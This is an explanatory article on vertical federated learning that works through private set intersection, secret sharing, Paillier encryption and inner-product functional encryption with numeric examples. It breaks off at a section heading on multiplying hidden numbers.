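# Protecting features and labels when organisations train a model together: functional encryption and secure computation

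## Training one model on records split between organisations

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one predictive model without pooling their records. A bank knows its customers' balances and repayments, and a shop knows what many of the same people buy. A model that uses both might judge a loan application better than the bank could alone, but privacy law or commercial caution often stops the two firms from sharing their files. Two cryptographic tools offer a way round this. Functional encryption uses a special key that reveals one chosen function of encrypted data and nothing more. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several computers work out a result without any of them seeing the inputs. Researchers use both to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors.

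### Split by column, split by record

The joint data can be seen as a table with one row per customer. The columns used to make a prediction are the features, and the outcome to predict is the label. When each organisation holds different columns about the same people, the data are vertically split. An organisation that contributes features, labels or both is a party, and the one that owns the outcomes is the label holder. Many papers call the label holder the "active party" and the rest "passive". In the bank's case, the label might be a repayment score that only the bank knows.

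In *Vertical Federated Learning*, a review of 136 articles, Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik (2022) suggest pairings such as an airline with a car rental agency, or a telecoms company with a cable TV provider. These firms are more willing to cooperate because they do not compete. Most methods assume that one party holds the labels, though the reviewers note that in practice several may hold them. The label holder can also come from outside the industry. In *FedV*, Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues (2021) describe banks that supply account features while a regulator supplies labels showing which clients have laundered money.

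The more familiar kind of federated learning deals with data split by record, or horizontally. For example, two hospitals run the same tests on different patients, so each has complete rows. Each can train the whole model on its own rows and send the updated weights to a server, which averages them. After training, each hospital has a full copy of the model and can use it alone. The bank and the shop cannot train this way because neither can compute a prediction or a gradient by itself. After training, each has only its own part of the model, so they must cooperate again for every new prediction.

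The messages are also more revealing. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that a hospital's update combines information from many patients and training steps, whereas the bank and the shop exchange numbers at every step about individual customers whom both can identify. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) call the exposure "severe" compared with record-split training in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*.

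### Matching the records

Before training, the parties must match their rows by customer. They usually do this with private set intersection, a protocol that finds the identifiers two lists have in common without disclosing the others. One version masks each identifier twice. The bank turns each customer's phone number or email address into a number x, raises it to a secret power s modulo a large prime, and sends the results to the shop. The shop raises each result to its own secret power t and returns them in the same order. The shop also sends its own customers' numbers, masked with t, and the bank raises those to the power s. Because (xˢ)ᵗ equals (xᵗ)ˢ, a customer on both lists produces the same doubly masked number, and the bank can spot the match. Recovering x from a masked value is computationally infeasible. The bank tells the shop which entries matched, and both firms put those rows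 in the same order.

This protects customers who appear on only one list, but each party still learns which of its customers are on the other's list. A hospital may not be allowed to disclose that. *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains on the union of the two lists, and each party invents features or labels for the people missing from its own. The parties then learn only the sizes of the lists and of their overlap. The invented entries distort the model's predicted probabilities, which must be corrected afterwards. *IDCloak* (2025) avoids the disclosure by keeping each match result in secret shares, random-looking pieces that reveal the result only when the parties combine them.

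Most work on training assumes perfectly matched rows, which may be a poor assumption. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, sampled 1,000 databases from a public collection drawn from Wikidata and checked how well the related pairs matched. Only 0.2% of pairs matched fully and exactly, and 3.5% matched in part. Another 70.9% shared columns but no exact record, and 25.4% had no column in common. These databases, whose tables average 118 rows, are a rough stand-in for customer files, which can often be matched by phone number. But Wu and colleagues also report that very few systems of this kind have reached real use, and a method that works only on exact matches excludes collaborations over houses, routes or products, which have no such identifier.

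### The gradient, and which parts of it cross the boundary

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2023), in *Quadratic Functional Encryption for Secure Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, give a compact notation for it. Let X be the table of features for the S records in the current batch, w the column of weights and y the labels. The predictions are Xw, and the prediction errors are

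u = y − Xw.

Training tries to make the average squared error, (1/S)·Σ uₛ², as small as possible. To see how one weight affects it, take record s and feature f. Raising the weight by a tiny amount raises the prediction by that amount times the feature value Xₛf, and lowers the error by as much. The derivative of uₛ² with respect to the weight is therefore −2·uₛ·Xₛf. Averaging over the batch and writing all the weights at once gives

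g = −(2/S)·uᵀX.

Each feature's entry in g is the sum, over all records, of the record's error times its value for that feature, multiplied by a scaling factor. The update is w ← w − αg, where the learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size.

An example with two records and two features is small enough to work through by hand. The bank holds one feature and the labels, the shop holds the other feature, and both weights are 1.

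| Record | Bank's feature | Shop's feature | Label | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The sum of error times feature is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 for the bank's feature and 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 for the shop's. With S = 2, the factor −2/S is −1, so the gradient is (−4, −11). Both weights should therefore rise, with the shop's rising more. A step with α = 0.01 moves them to 1.04 and 1.11 and cuts the average squared error from 2.5 to about 1.33.

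With all the numbers on one desk this is trivial. The difficulty shows once the error is written out by party. Let Xᵢ be the columns of party i and wᵢ the matching weights. Then

uᵀXᵢ = yᵀXᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼᵀXⱼᵀXᵢ,

where the sum runs over all parties j, including i itself. For the bank's feature the terms are:

- labels times the bank's feature: 6·2 + 7·1 = 19, which the bank can compute alone;
- the bank's feature times itself: 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, also local;
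- the shop's feature times the bank's: 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, which neither can compute alone.

The bank's entry is therefore 19 − 5 − 10 = 4, as found above. The shop's entry has two terms that need data from both organisations. One is the same 10, and the other is the product of the bank's labels and the shop's feature, 6·3 + 7·4 = 46. The shop can compute only the square of its own feature, 9 + 16 = 25, locally. Its entry is 46 − 10 − 25 = 11.

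The difficulty comes from those mixed terms, which multiply one organisation's numbers by another's when data is split vertically. When data is split by record, each product uses numbers from a single party, so a server only needs to add up finished results. Xu and colleagues observe that, with vertically split data and no cryptography, the parties must either show each other their partial results or expose their data to the aggregator, the server that combines the parties' messages and updates the model. In the example, the shop's partial predictions are its feature times a weight of 1, so sharing them would reveal its raw data, (3, 4).

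Nonlinear models complicate the algebra a little. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped function before comparing it with the label. Its gradient is still error times feature, but the error no longer splits into simple products. Several of the methods that Xu and colleagues surveyed therefore replace the S-shaped function with a polynomial approximation, which may reduce accuracy.

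### Neural networks without protection

Neural networks are commonly divided into pieces for this kind of training. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company Visa, describes the unprotected version before adding any safeguards. Each party keeps a local model, and a server keeps a global model that takes the local models' outputs as its input.

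1. Each party runs its features for the current batch through its local model and obtains an embedding for each record, a short list of numbers that condenses what the features say about that customer. It sends the embeddings to the server.
2. The server joins the embeddings record by record, feeds them into the global model and compares the predictions with the labels.
3. It computes the gradient for the global model's weights and updates them.
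4. It also computes, for each record, how the loss would change if each party's embedding changed, and returns these per-record gradients to the party concerned.
5. Each party combines the returned gradient with the derivative of its own local model, which it can work out alone, and updates its local weights. This is the chain rule of calculus, carried out in two places.

In many systems the label holder plays the part of the server, which keeps the labels at home.

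The linear model is the simplest case of this scheme. The shop's embeddings are its partial predictions, 3 and 4, and the bank's are 2 and 1. The server adds the two embeddings for each record, gets 5 and 5, and returns −1 and −2, which are the prediction errors with the sign reversed. The shop multiplies these by its own feature values and adds the products to get its entry in the gradient, −1·3 − 2·4 = −11.

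The raw tables stay with their owners, but the server sees the labels and every party's embedding for every record. Each party sees one gradient per record, computed directly from that customer's label, and can sometimes recover the label from it. The trained global model is also visible. Embeddings and gradients can reveal private data. Yu and colleagues describe an attack called CAFE that reconstructs training data from gradients for batches of up to 100 records, whereas an earlier attack designed for record-split training worked on batches of up to 8.

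### Whom the parties have to trust

Any claim that a protocol is secure assumes a particular kind of adversary. A semi-honest participant follows the protocol but tries to learn more from everything it receives. A malicious participant may do anything, including sending false numbers or dropping out at a chosen moment. Collusion means that several participants pool what they see, which can break a scheme that is secure against each of them alone.

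Nearly all methods for vertically split data start by assuming that the parties are semi-honest. Jin and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that established companies would lose more in reputation and legal liability than they could gain by cheating. That is reasonable for firms bound by contract, provided someone would notice the cheating. Yu and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with gradients while keeping the model accurate enough to pass inspection, and the risk to their reputation does little to deter them.

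The designs make different assumptions about collusion. Xu and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, allow all parties but one to collude against the last, but require that the aggregator collude with nobody. Jin and colleagues split the aggregator's work across three servers, and their guarantee holds if one server is corrupt but fails if two collude. Organisations choosing a design have to judge which assumption is realistic for them. For instance, a participating bank that runs the aggregator itself already violates the assumption that the aggregator colludes with nobody.

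### Input privacy, output privacy and differential privacy

Input privacy means that participants learn nothing from the computation beyond the outputs they agreed to disclose. It does not limit what those outputs reveal. If the bank and the shop agreed to disclose the predictions (5, 5), the bank could subtract its own contribution of (2, 1) to get the shop's (3, 4) without breaking any encryption.

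Output privacy requires that the agreed outputs reveal little about any single record. The usual concern is membership inference, in which someone with access to a finished model works out whether a given person was in the training data. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for vertically split data. Yu and colleagues set it aside, since record alignment tells the parties who is in the data anyway. Jin and colleagues count it as a main threat, because outsiders who query the deployed model took no part in the alignment. Both are right about the adversary they consider, so membership inference is a concern for a company that plans to sell access to its model.

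Differential privacy turns output privacy into a number. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Every outcome has nearly the same probability whether or not a given record is present. A small ε tightly limits the difference in probability, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure.

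*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) states the same condition in terms of an observer who sees the output and guesses whether the record was there. If P_FA is the rate of false alarms and P_MD is the rate of missed detections, the guarantee is that P_FA + e^ε·P_MD and e^ε·P_FA + P_MD are both at least 1 − δ. When the two error rates are equal and δ is 0, neither can fall below 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is about 27% at ε = 1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At ε = 10 it is about 0.005%, which is almost no protection in the worst case. Jin and colleagues report experiments across this range, so a reader learns very little about a system's protection from the bare statement that it "has differential privacy". The US standards institute NIST has published guidance on assessing such statements, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais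 and colleagues, 2025).

In practice, the guarantee comes from adding random noise to whatever leaves the computation, and no later processing of the noisy output can weaken it. The noise reduces accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on where it is added. Jin and colleagues found that protecting each record's gradient separately would take so much noise that the gradients would be useless, while protecting their sum over a whole batch takes far less.

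## Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption for joint regression, up to 2020

The tools for computing mixed products privately are older than federated learning. Andrew Yao's garbled circuits date from 1986, Donald Beaver's multiplication triples from 1991 and Pascal Paillier's encryption scheme from 1999. For a long time they were too slow to train models on anything but small tables. In 2017 three research groups used them to fit regression models to datasets that reached a million records or more. Their methods differ in whom the parties must trust.

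### Multiplying numbers that nobody may see

In additive secret sharing, the random-looking pieces add up to the hidden number. All arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, typically 2⁶⁴ but 100 in this example. To share its feature value 3, the shop draws a random number, say 62, keeps it, and sends the bank 3 − 62, which wraps round to 41. The bank learns nothing from 41, because every possible feature value was equally likely to produce it. To add shared numbers, each side adds its own pieces without exchanging any messages, and the two totals are pieces of the sum.

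Multiplication is harder, and this is where Beaver's triples come in. A triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab. The two sides hold all three in shares before any data arrive, and neither knows the values. To multiply x by z, they publish the differences d = x − a and e = z − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random and unknown. Then

xz = (d + a)(e + b) = de + d·b + e·a + c.

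Since d and e are public, each side can work out its share of the right-hand side from its own shares of a, b and c. One of them, here the bank, also adds de. For the first record of the running example, where the shop's feature is 3 and the bank's is 2:

| | Value | Bank's share | Shop's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's feature, x | 3 | 41 | 62 |
| Bank's feature, z | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| Random a | 58 | 20 | 38 |
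| Random b | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| c = ab | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| d = x − a (published) | 45 | 21 | 24 |
| e = z − b (published) | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Product xz | 6 | 22 | 84 |

The last two shares add to 106, which wraps round to 6. Computing the second record's product, 4·1, uses another triple. Adding the shares of both products gives shares of 10, the mixed term in the gradient, and neither firm has seen the other's column.

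Comparisons and divisions are hard to do with this arithmetic, and garbled circuits handle them better. One party, the garbler, writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each pair of input keys and shuffles the resulting table. The other party, the evaluator, receives all the tables but only one key per input wire, so it can decrypt one row per gate and evaluate the whole circuit without learning which bits the keys represent. It obtains the keys for its own inputs by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. A final list maps the output keys back to bits. The number of messages does not depend on the function's complexity, but the circuits are large. Multiplying two ℓ-bit numbers takes on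 the order of ℓ² gates.

### Linear regression as a system of equations

Gascón, Schoppmann and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data*, avoided gradient steps altogether. The best weights for a linear model solve a set of equations,

(XᵀX/n + λI)·w = Xᵀy/n,

where n is the number of records, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. With λ = 0 and both sides multiplied by n, the running example becomes

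5·w_bank + 10·w_shop = 19
10·w_bank + 25·w_shop = 46.

The solution is 0.6 and 1.6, which reproduces both labels exactly. Only the mixed terms, 10 and 46, need a joint computation.

In the protocol's first stage, pairs of parties compute shares of the mixed terms. Each column belongs entirely to one party, so a simpler variant of the triple is enough. A trusted initialiser gives each party a random column and a share of the inner product of the two random columns. One party then sends its real column plus its random one, the other sends its real column minus its random one, and each computes its share of the mixed term locally. In the second stage, a service provider garbles a circuit that combines the shares and solves the equations. An evaluator runs the circuit and returns the result in garbled form, so only the data owners learn the weights.

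Removing the trusted initialiser makes the computation much slower. With 500,000 records and 100 features split between two parties, the first stage took under five minutes with an initialiser and just over seven hours with oblivious transfer instead. A garbled circuit would have been slower still, since one inner product of a million entries took more than 90 minutes.

The second stage's running time depends on the number of features, not the number of records. For 500 features, a standard exact method took more than 24 hours, while 15 rounds of an approximate solver took less than four and a half hours. Gascón and colleagues also ran the full system on nine public datasets, the largest with 4.2 million records. With 64-bit numbers and the approximate solver, the prediction error was within 0.2% of an unprotected regression's, and the runs took from 13 seconds to almost four hours.

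If the participants are semi-honest, the parties learn the final weights but nothing about the intermediate values, provided that the service provider and the evaluator collude neither with each other nor with a data owner. The method also works for more than two parties, and the experiments included up to five. It only works for models whose weights solve a linear system, which rules out logistic regression and neural networks.

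### SecureML: two servers and gradient descent

Gradient descent has no such restriction. *SecureML*, a 2017 system by Mohassel and Zhang, lets any number of data owners split their tables into shares and send them to two servers. The servers carry out every training step on shares, and the weights also stay in shares until the end. The servers can be run by outside companies or by two of the data owners, so the bank and the shop could run one each. The scheme tolerates collusion among any number of data owners and one server, but fails if the two servers collude.

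Two refinements made this fast. The servers use triples of whole matrices, so each data value needs masking only once during training. They also store decimals as whole numbers, and after each multiplication, each server cuts the surplus digits off its own shares. With overwhelming probability, the result is off by at most one unit in the last binary place, and this error did not affect accuracy in tests on two datasets.

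For logistic regression, Mohassel and Zhang replaced the S-shaped function with three straight pieces: 0 for scores below −½, the score plus ½ in the middle, and 1 above ½. A small garbled circuit finds which piece applies. On images of handwritten digits, the approximation reached 98.62% accuracy, compared with 98.64% for the true function.

On a local network, training on a million records with 784 features took 22.3 seconds for a linear model and 149.7 seconds for a logistic model. These times exclude preparing the triples, which accounts for most of the work. Preparing them for 100,000 records with 500 features, a table of about 380 MB, required the following resources.

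| Source of the triples | Local network | Across the United States | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 8,722 s | 8,782 s | 600 MB |
| Oblivious transfer | 378 s | about 20,000 s (estimate) | 95 GB |
| Data owners | 20 s | not measured separately | 3.4 GB |

The fastest option, in which data owners make the triples, weakens the guarantee. A data owner can then help a server unmask the data it receives, so the guarantee holds only if no server colludes with any data owner. Under that assumption, SecureML was 1,110 times faster than the system of Gascón and colleagues on a table of this size over a local network, and 31 times faster over a long-distance one.

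Distance slows training because the servers must exchange messages at every step. With one server on each US coast, the time rose from 22.3 seconds to 2,292. Two passes over a million records in batches of 128 take 15,625 steps, each with two exchanges and a delay of 72 milliseconds per exchange. These delays total 2,250 seconds, so the servers spent nearly all their time waiting. Mohassel and Zhang also trained a small neural network, but judged it impractical over such a distance.

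### Paillier encryption, and a coordinator with the key

Additively homomorphic encryption lets the parties do without triples and keep their tables at home. In Paillier's scheme the private key is a pair of large random primes, p and q, and the public key is their product N. Anyone can encrypt a number x smaller than N by drawing a random r and computing

E(x) = (1 + N)ˣ · rᴺ mod N².

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers, and raising a ciphertext to a known power k multiplies the hidden number by k:

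E(x)·E(z) = (1 + N)ˣ⁺ᶻ · (r₁r₂)ᴺ = E(x + z), and E(x)ᵏ = E(kx).

Whoever knows p and q can raise the ciphertext to the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which cancels the random factor, and then solve for x. In the running example, if the bank sends E(2) and E(1), the shop can compute E(2)³·E(1)⁴ = E(10) without being able to decrypt anything. The scheme cannot multiply two hidden numbers, so the party multiplying them must know one of them.

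A logistic model does not fit this arithmetic, because its S-shaped function is neither a sum nor a product. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*, therefore replaced the logistic loss with the first terms of its Taylor series around zero:

log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) ≈ log 2 − t/2 + t²/8.

Here t is the model's score for a record, with its sign reversed if the outcome is negative. With labels written as 0 and 1, the gradient becomes

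g ≈ (1/S)·(¼Xw − y + ½)ᵀX.

The approximation replaces the predicted probability in the exact gradient, which follows an S-curve, with the straight line ½ + ¼Xw. The two are close at a score of 1, where the line gives 0.75 and the curve 0.73. At a score of 4, the curve gives 0.98 but the line gives 1.5, which is not a probability.

Hardy and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line and, after rescaling the features, found accuracy and ranking quality within 1.8 percentage points of true logistic regression on nine public datasets. Mohassel and Zhang reported that approximating the curve with a degree-2 polynomial cut accuracy on the digit images to 42%, and that they needed degree 10 to match the true function. The two results are compatible because the straight line is, in effect, linear regression, which often classifies quite well. Mohassel and Zhang's polynomial diverges at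 both ends and did worse than plain linear regression.

Their protocol adds a coordinator to the two data owners. The coordinator first matches the rows by comparing hashed fragments of names, birth dates and similar details, which tolerates spelling mistakes. Hardy and colleagues cite a census operation in which exact matching would have missed a quarter of the true matches. The coordinator tells each firm how to reorder its rows and sends both an encrypted flag for every row, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The firms can use the flags without learning which customers they share. With the bank as label holder, training on each batch then goes as follows:

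1. The coordinator sends the current weights to the bank.
2. For each record in the batch, the bank computes a quarter of its own partial score, subtracts the label and adds ½. It multiplies the result by the record's encrypted flag and sends the encrypted value to the shop, along with the weights and the list of rows.
3. The shop adds a quarter of its own partial score, multiplied by the same flag. It now holds the approximate prediction error of each record, with the sign reversed, in encrypted form.
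4. The shop multiplies these encrypted errors by its feature columns and adds up the products, which gives its part of the gradient. It sends this and the encrypted errors to the bank.
5. The bank does the same with its own columns and sends both parts of the gradient to the coordinator.
6. The coordinator decrypts the gradient and updates the weights.

The coordinator sees every batch's gradient, all the weights, the loss on a set of held-out records and the flags showing which rows match, but it never receives the error of a single record. The bank and the shop also see all the weights, including those for each other's features, and can work out each gradient from the change in weights between steps. SecureML and the protocol of Gascón and colleagues reveal none of these intermediate values. Hardy and colleagues state that they do not protect against what the model and its updates reveal.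 They also point out that if a batch contains only one matched customer, the gradient reveals that customer's label.

In step 2, the bank sends encrypted values that combine its features with its labels, record by record. If the shop and the coordinator collude, they can decrypt all of these values with the coordinator's key. The protocol simply assumes that no two participants collude.

In a test on about 160,000 loan applicants, with the features split evenly between two parties, the system came within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary logistic regression on perfectly matched data, although about 1% of its matches were wrong. Hardy and colleagues also proved that such errors do limited harm under certain conditions, and that mixing up customers with different labels does more harm than mixing up customers with the same label. Encryption slowed the computation about a hundredfold. One pass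 over a million records took hours. With 100 features and batches of 100, it would send about 1 GB.

### Key lengths after the factoring records of 2026

Those timings used 1,024-bit keys. Anyone who can factor N can get the private key. Like RSA numbers, N is the product of two large primes, so records for factoring RSA numbers apply directly to Paillier. Two RSA numbers were factored in September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

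The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work. That would be roughly 900 processor-years, which a company with a large computing cluster could carry out. A 1,024-bit Paillier key is therefore no longer adequate. Data from old training runs is also at risk, because a shop that kept the bank's encrypted values could decrypt them once someone factors the key.

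By the same extrapolation, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times the work of the September record. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers that length out of reach of conventional computers. Moving to 2,048-bit keys doubles the size of every ciphertext, so the 1 GB per pass becomes 2 GB, and makes each operation several times slower. The timings from 2017 therefore understate how long the method would take with these keys. Quantum computers would break the longer keys as well, and the US standards institute NIST plans to disallow RSA after 2035. Additive shares do not depend on factoring, although triples made with Paillier encryption do.

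### What later designs tried to change

Later work tried to avoid the straight-line approximation and reduce the number of messages. The protocol of Hardy and colleagues needs four sequential messages per batch, so a pass over a million records in batches of 100 takes 40,000 messages. It also supports only two data owners, because the encrypted errors travel from one to the other and back. Xu and colleagues designed FedV to remove all three limits and compared its running time with that of this protocol. Research on secret sharing continued separately, and some later systems divide the work among three servers.

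## Functional encryption and what its keys reveal, 2011 to 2022

In Hardy and colleagues' protocol, the coordinator holds a private key that can decrypt every ciphertext. Functional encryption instead gives the server functional keys, each of which reveals the value of only one function.

Boneh's talk *Functional Encryption* used a spam filter to show how functional encryption differs from homomorphic encryption. A mail server that tests homomorphically encrypted messages gets an encrypted result, which it can attach to the message but cannot act on, because only the recipient can decrypt it. With a functional key for the spam test, the server can read the result and delete the spam, while the rest of the message stays hidden. An aggregator similarly needs the gradient in the clear to update the weights.

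### The definition and the security game

Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2011), in *Functional Encryption*, gave the first general definition. A scheme consists of four algorithms:

1. Setup produces a public key and a master secret key.
2. Key generation takes the master secret and a function f, and produces the functional key for f.
3. Encryption takes the public key and a message x, and produces a ciphertext.
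4. Decryption takes a ciphertext and the functional key for f, and returns f(x).

The key authority runs the first two. It never needs to see a ciphertext, but the master secret lets it make a key for any function the scheme supports, which may include one that returns part of x. Xu and colleagues therefore require every other participant to trust it fully. Some schemes published since 2018 have no such authority.

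Boneh and his co-authors defined security with a game. An adversary receives the public key, requests as many functional keys as it likes, and then submits two messages, x₀ and x₁. A challenger encrypts one of them at random and returns the ciphertext. The adversary may request more keys before guessing which message was encrypted. Every key it obtains must be for a function f that gives the same result on both messages. Otherwise, the adversary could decrypt the ciphertext and compare the result with f(x₀) and f(x₁). The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Because one adversary collects all the keys, the game also covers users who pool theirs.

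For some functions this test is too weak. Suppose the permitted function is easy to compute, infeasible to reverse, and never maps two inputs to the same output. A broken scheme that reveals x to the key holder would still pass, because the test requires x₀ and x₁ to give equal results. Here that means x₀ = x₁, and nobody can tell two identical messages apart. Boneh and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, in which a simulator that knows only the permitted results must produce everything the adversary sees. They proved that no scheme can meet their version of this standard in the ordinary model of computation, even for a fairly simple function. Some schemes can meet it if the proof treats a hash function as a perfectly random function. Most later work has kept the original game-based test.

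Functional encryption for a short, fixed list of functions can be built from ordinary public-key encryption. The sender computes every permitted result and encrypts each under its own public key, and the authority hands out the matching private keys. But the ciphertext grows with the number of functions, and the sender must know them all in advance. This method doesn't work for training, because the function changes at every step along with the weights. Researchers found schemes for arbitrary functions, but these were far too slow to use in practice.

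### A scheme for inner products

Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products*, restricted their schemes to one useful function, the inner product. Decrypting an encrypted list of numbers x with a key for a list y reveals only ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … . A weighted average of a student's marks is an inner product, and so is each entry in the gradient of a linear model.

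The scheme works in a group of prime order p with a generator g. Computing gᵃ from a is easy, but recovering a, the discrete logarithm of gᵃ, is infeasible when a is large and random.

- For setup, the authority draws a secret number sᵢ for each position in the list and publishes hᵢ = g^(sᵢ).
- To encrypt x, the sender draws a random r and computes gʳ and, for each position, hᵢʳ · g^(xᵢ), which equals g^(sᵢr + xᵢ).
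- The functional key for y is a single number, k = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …
- To decrypt, the key holder raises each masked entry to the power yᵢ, multiplies the results together and divides by (gʳ)ᵏ.

In the exponent, the last step computes Σ yᵢ(sᵢr + xᵢ) − rk. The terms containing r cancel, which leaves ⟨x, y⟩.

In the running example, the bank's feature column is (2, 1) and the prediction errors are (1, 2). The bank encrypts its column, and the aggregator has a key for the errors.

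| Quantity | Who computes it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Master secret, s | Key authority | (3, 5) |
| Functional key for (1, 2) | Key authority | 1·3 + 2·5 = 13 |
| Randomness, r | Bank | 7 |
| Exponents in the ciphertext | Bank | 7, 3·7 + 2 = 23 and 5·7 + 1 = 36 |
| Exponent after decryption | Aggregator | 23 + 2·36 − 7·13 = 4 |

The result is the bank's entry in the gradient before scaling. The aggregator receives g⁷, g²³ and g³⁶, never the exponents themselves.

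Security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, which states that no efficient method can tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group, given gᵃ and gᵇ. The mask on each entry xᵢ is g^(sᵢr). An outsider sees g^(sᵢ) and gʳ, so the mask looks random and hides xᵢ.

The aggregator also holds a key, so the proof has to show that the key reveals only the inner product, 4. The columns (2, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2) all have an inner product of 4 with (1, 2). In the security game, every key the adversary obtains must likewise give the same inner product for both of its candidate messages. Abdalla and colleagues showed that the challenger could then encrypt a random mixture of the two candidates without the adversary noticing. This mixture contains no information about which candidate the challenger picked. Their proof covers adversaries that choose both messages before seeing the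 public key, and Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé removed that restriction in 2016.

In this scheme, a ciphertext has one more group element than the list has entries, so a list of 1,000 values takes about 32 kB on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve. The functional key is one number of about 32 bytes, however long the list is.

### Why the results have to be small

Decryption gives g⁴, and the aggregator can find the exponent 4 only by searching, for instance by computing g, g², g³ and g⁴ until one matches. A faster search that stores a table of powers takes about √B steps when the exponent lies in a range of B values. This is quick for small ranges but infeasible for numbers as large as the secrets.

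Decimals make the range grow quickly, because the parties must first scale them up to whole numbers. Suppose features and errors lie between −10 and 10 and the parties keep three decimal places. Each product can then reach 10⁸, and the sum over a batch of 1,000 records can fall anywhere between −10¹¹ and 10¹¹. Searching that range takes about 450,000 steps, or about 450 million with six decimal places, and the search is repeated for every feature in every batch. Each decimal place added to both features and errors makes the search ten times longer.

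Abdalla and colleagues also gave a version that avoids the search. It relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo q when each equation is off by a small random amount. Decryption gives the inner product plus a little noise, which rounding removes, but the functional key is a long list of numbers instead of one.

Functional encryption can lengthen neural network training from seconds to hours. *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025) compared several systems on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Two passes over the training images took 6.8 seconds without encryption. They took 52 hours with CryptoNN, a 2019 system built on inner-product encryption, and 2 hours with a successor, FENet. The searches account for part of the added time, and the encryption and other group operations account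 for the rest.

### Inputs from several parties

In the 2015 scheme, one sender encrypts the whole list. Vertically split data need a function of several ciphertexts made by different organisations. *Multi-Input Functional Encryption*, by Goldwasser, Goyal and colleagues (2013), introduced this extension to draw aggregate information from several data sources. The following year, the group merged its work with that of a second group that had reached the same idea independently. Their joint paper, *Multi-input Functional Encryption* by Goldwasser, Gordon and colleagues, relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, which had no practical version at the time. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two programs of equal size that compute the same function.

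Restricting the task to inner products again made it manageable. *Multi-Input Inner-Product Functional Encryption from Pairings* (Abdalla, Gay and colleagues, 2016) presented the first such scheme from standard assumptions, for any reasonable number of parties. *Multi-input functional encryption for inner products* (Catalano, Fiore and colleagues, 2018) avoided pairings, a slow operation on elliptic curves. It gave versions based on DDH, on LWE and on composite residuosity, the assumption behind Paillier's encryption. The LWE and composite residuosity versions also avoid the discrete-logarithm search, so they can handle large results.

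In the 2018 construction, each party masks its number before encrypting it with a single-input scheme. Suppose the aggregator is allowed to learn the sum of two partial predictions, the bank's 2 and the shop's 3. The authority gives the bank a secret mask of 40 and the shop one of 17, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. The aggregator decrypts 42 and 20, but learns nothing from either number alone. The functional key includes the sum of the masks, 57, which the aggregator subtracts to get 42 + 20 − 57 = 5.

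A multi-input key works on any combination of the parties' ciphertexts, which creates a risk known as mix-and-match. If two clients encrypt two values each, a key holder may be able to compute four results instead of two, as Wang, Han and Meng (2025) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption*. If the bank encrypts 2 in one round and 1 in the next, and the shop encrypts 3 and then 4, the intended sums are 5 and 5. Pairing the bank's first value with the shop's second gives 6, so the key holder learns that the shop's number rose by 1. The security definition allows this because 6 is a valid output of the permitted function.

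Multi-client functional encryption fixes the problem by attaching a tag to each ciphertext, a marker that ties it to one training round. Ciphertexts combine only if their tags match. (Cryptographers call the tag a "label", which has nothing to do with the outcomes a model predicts.)

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

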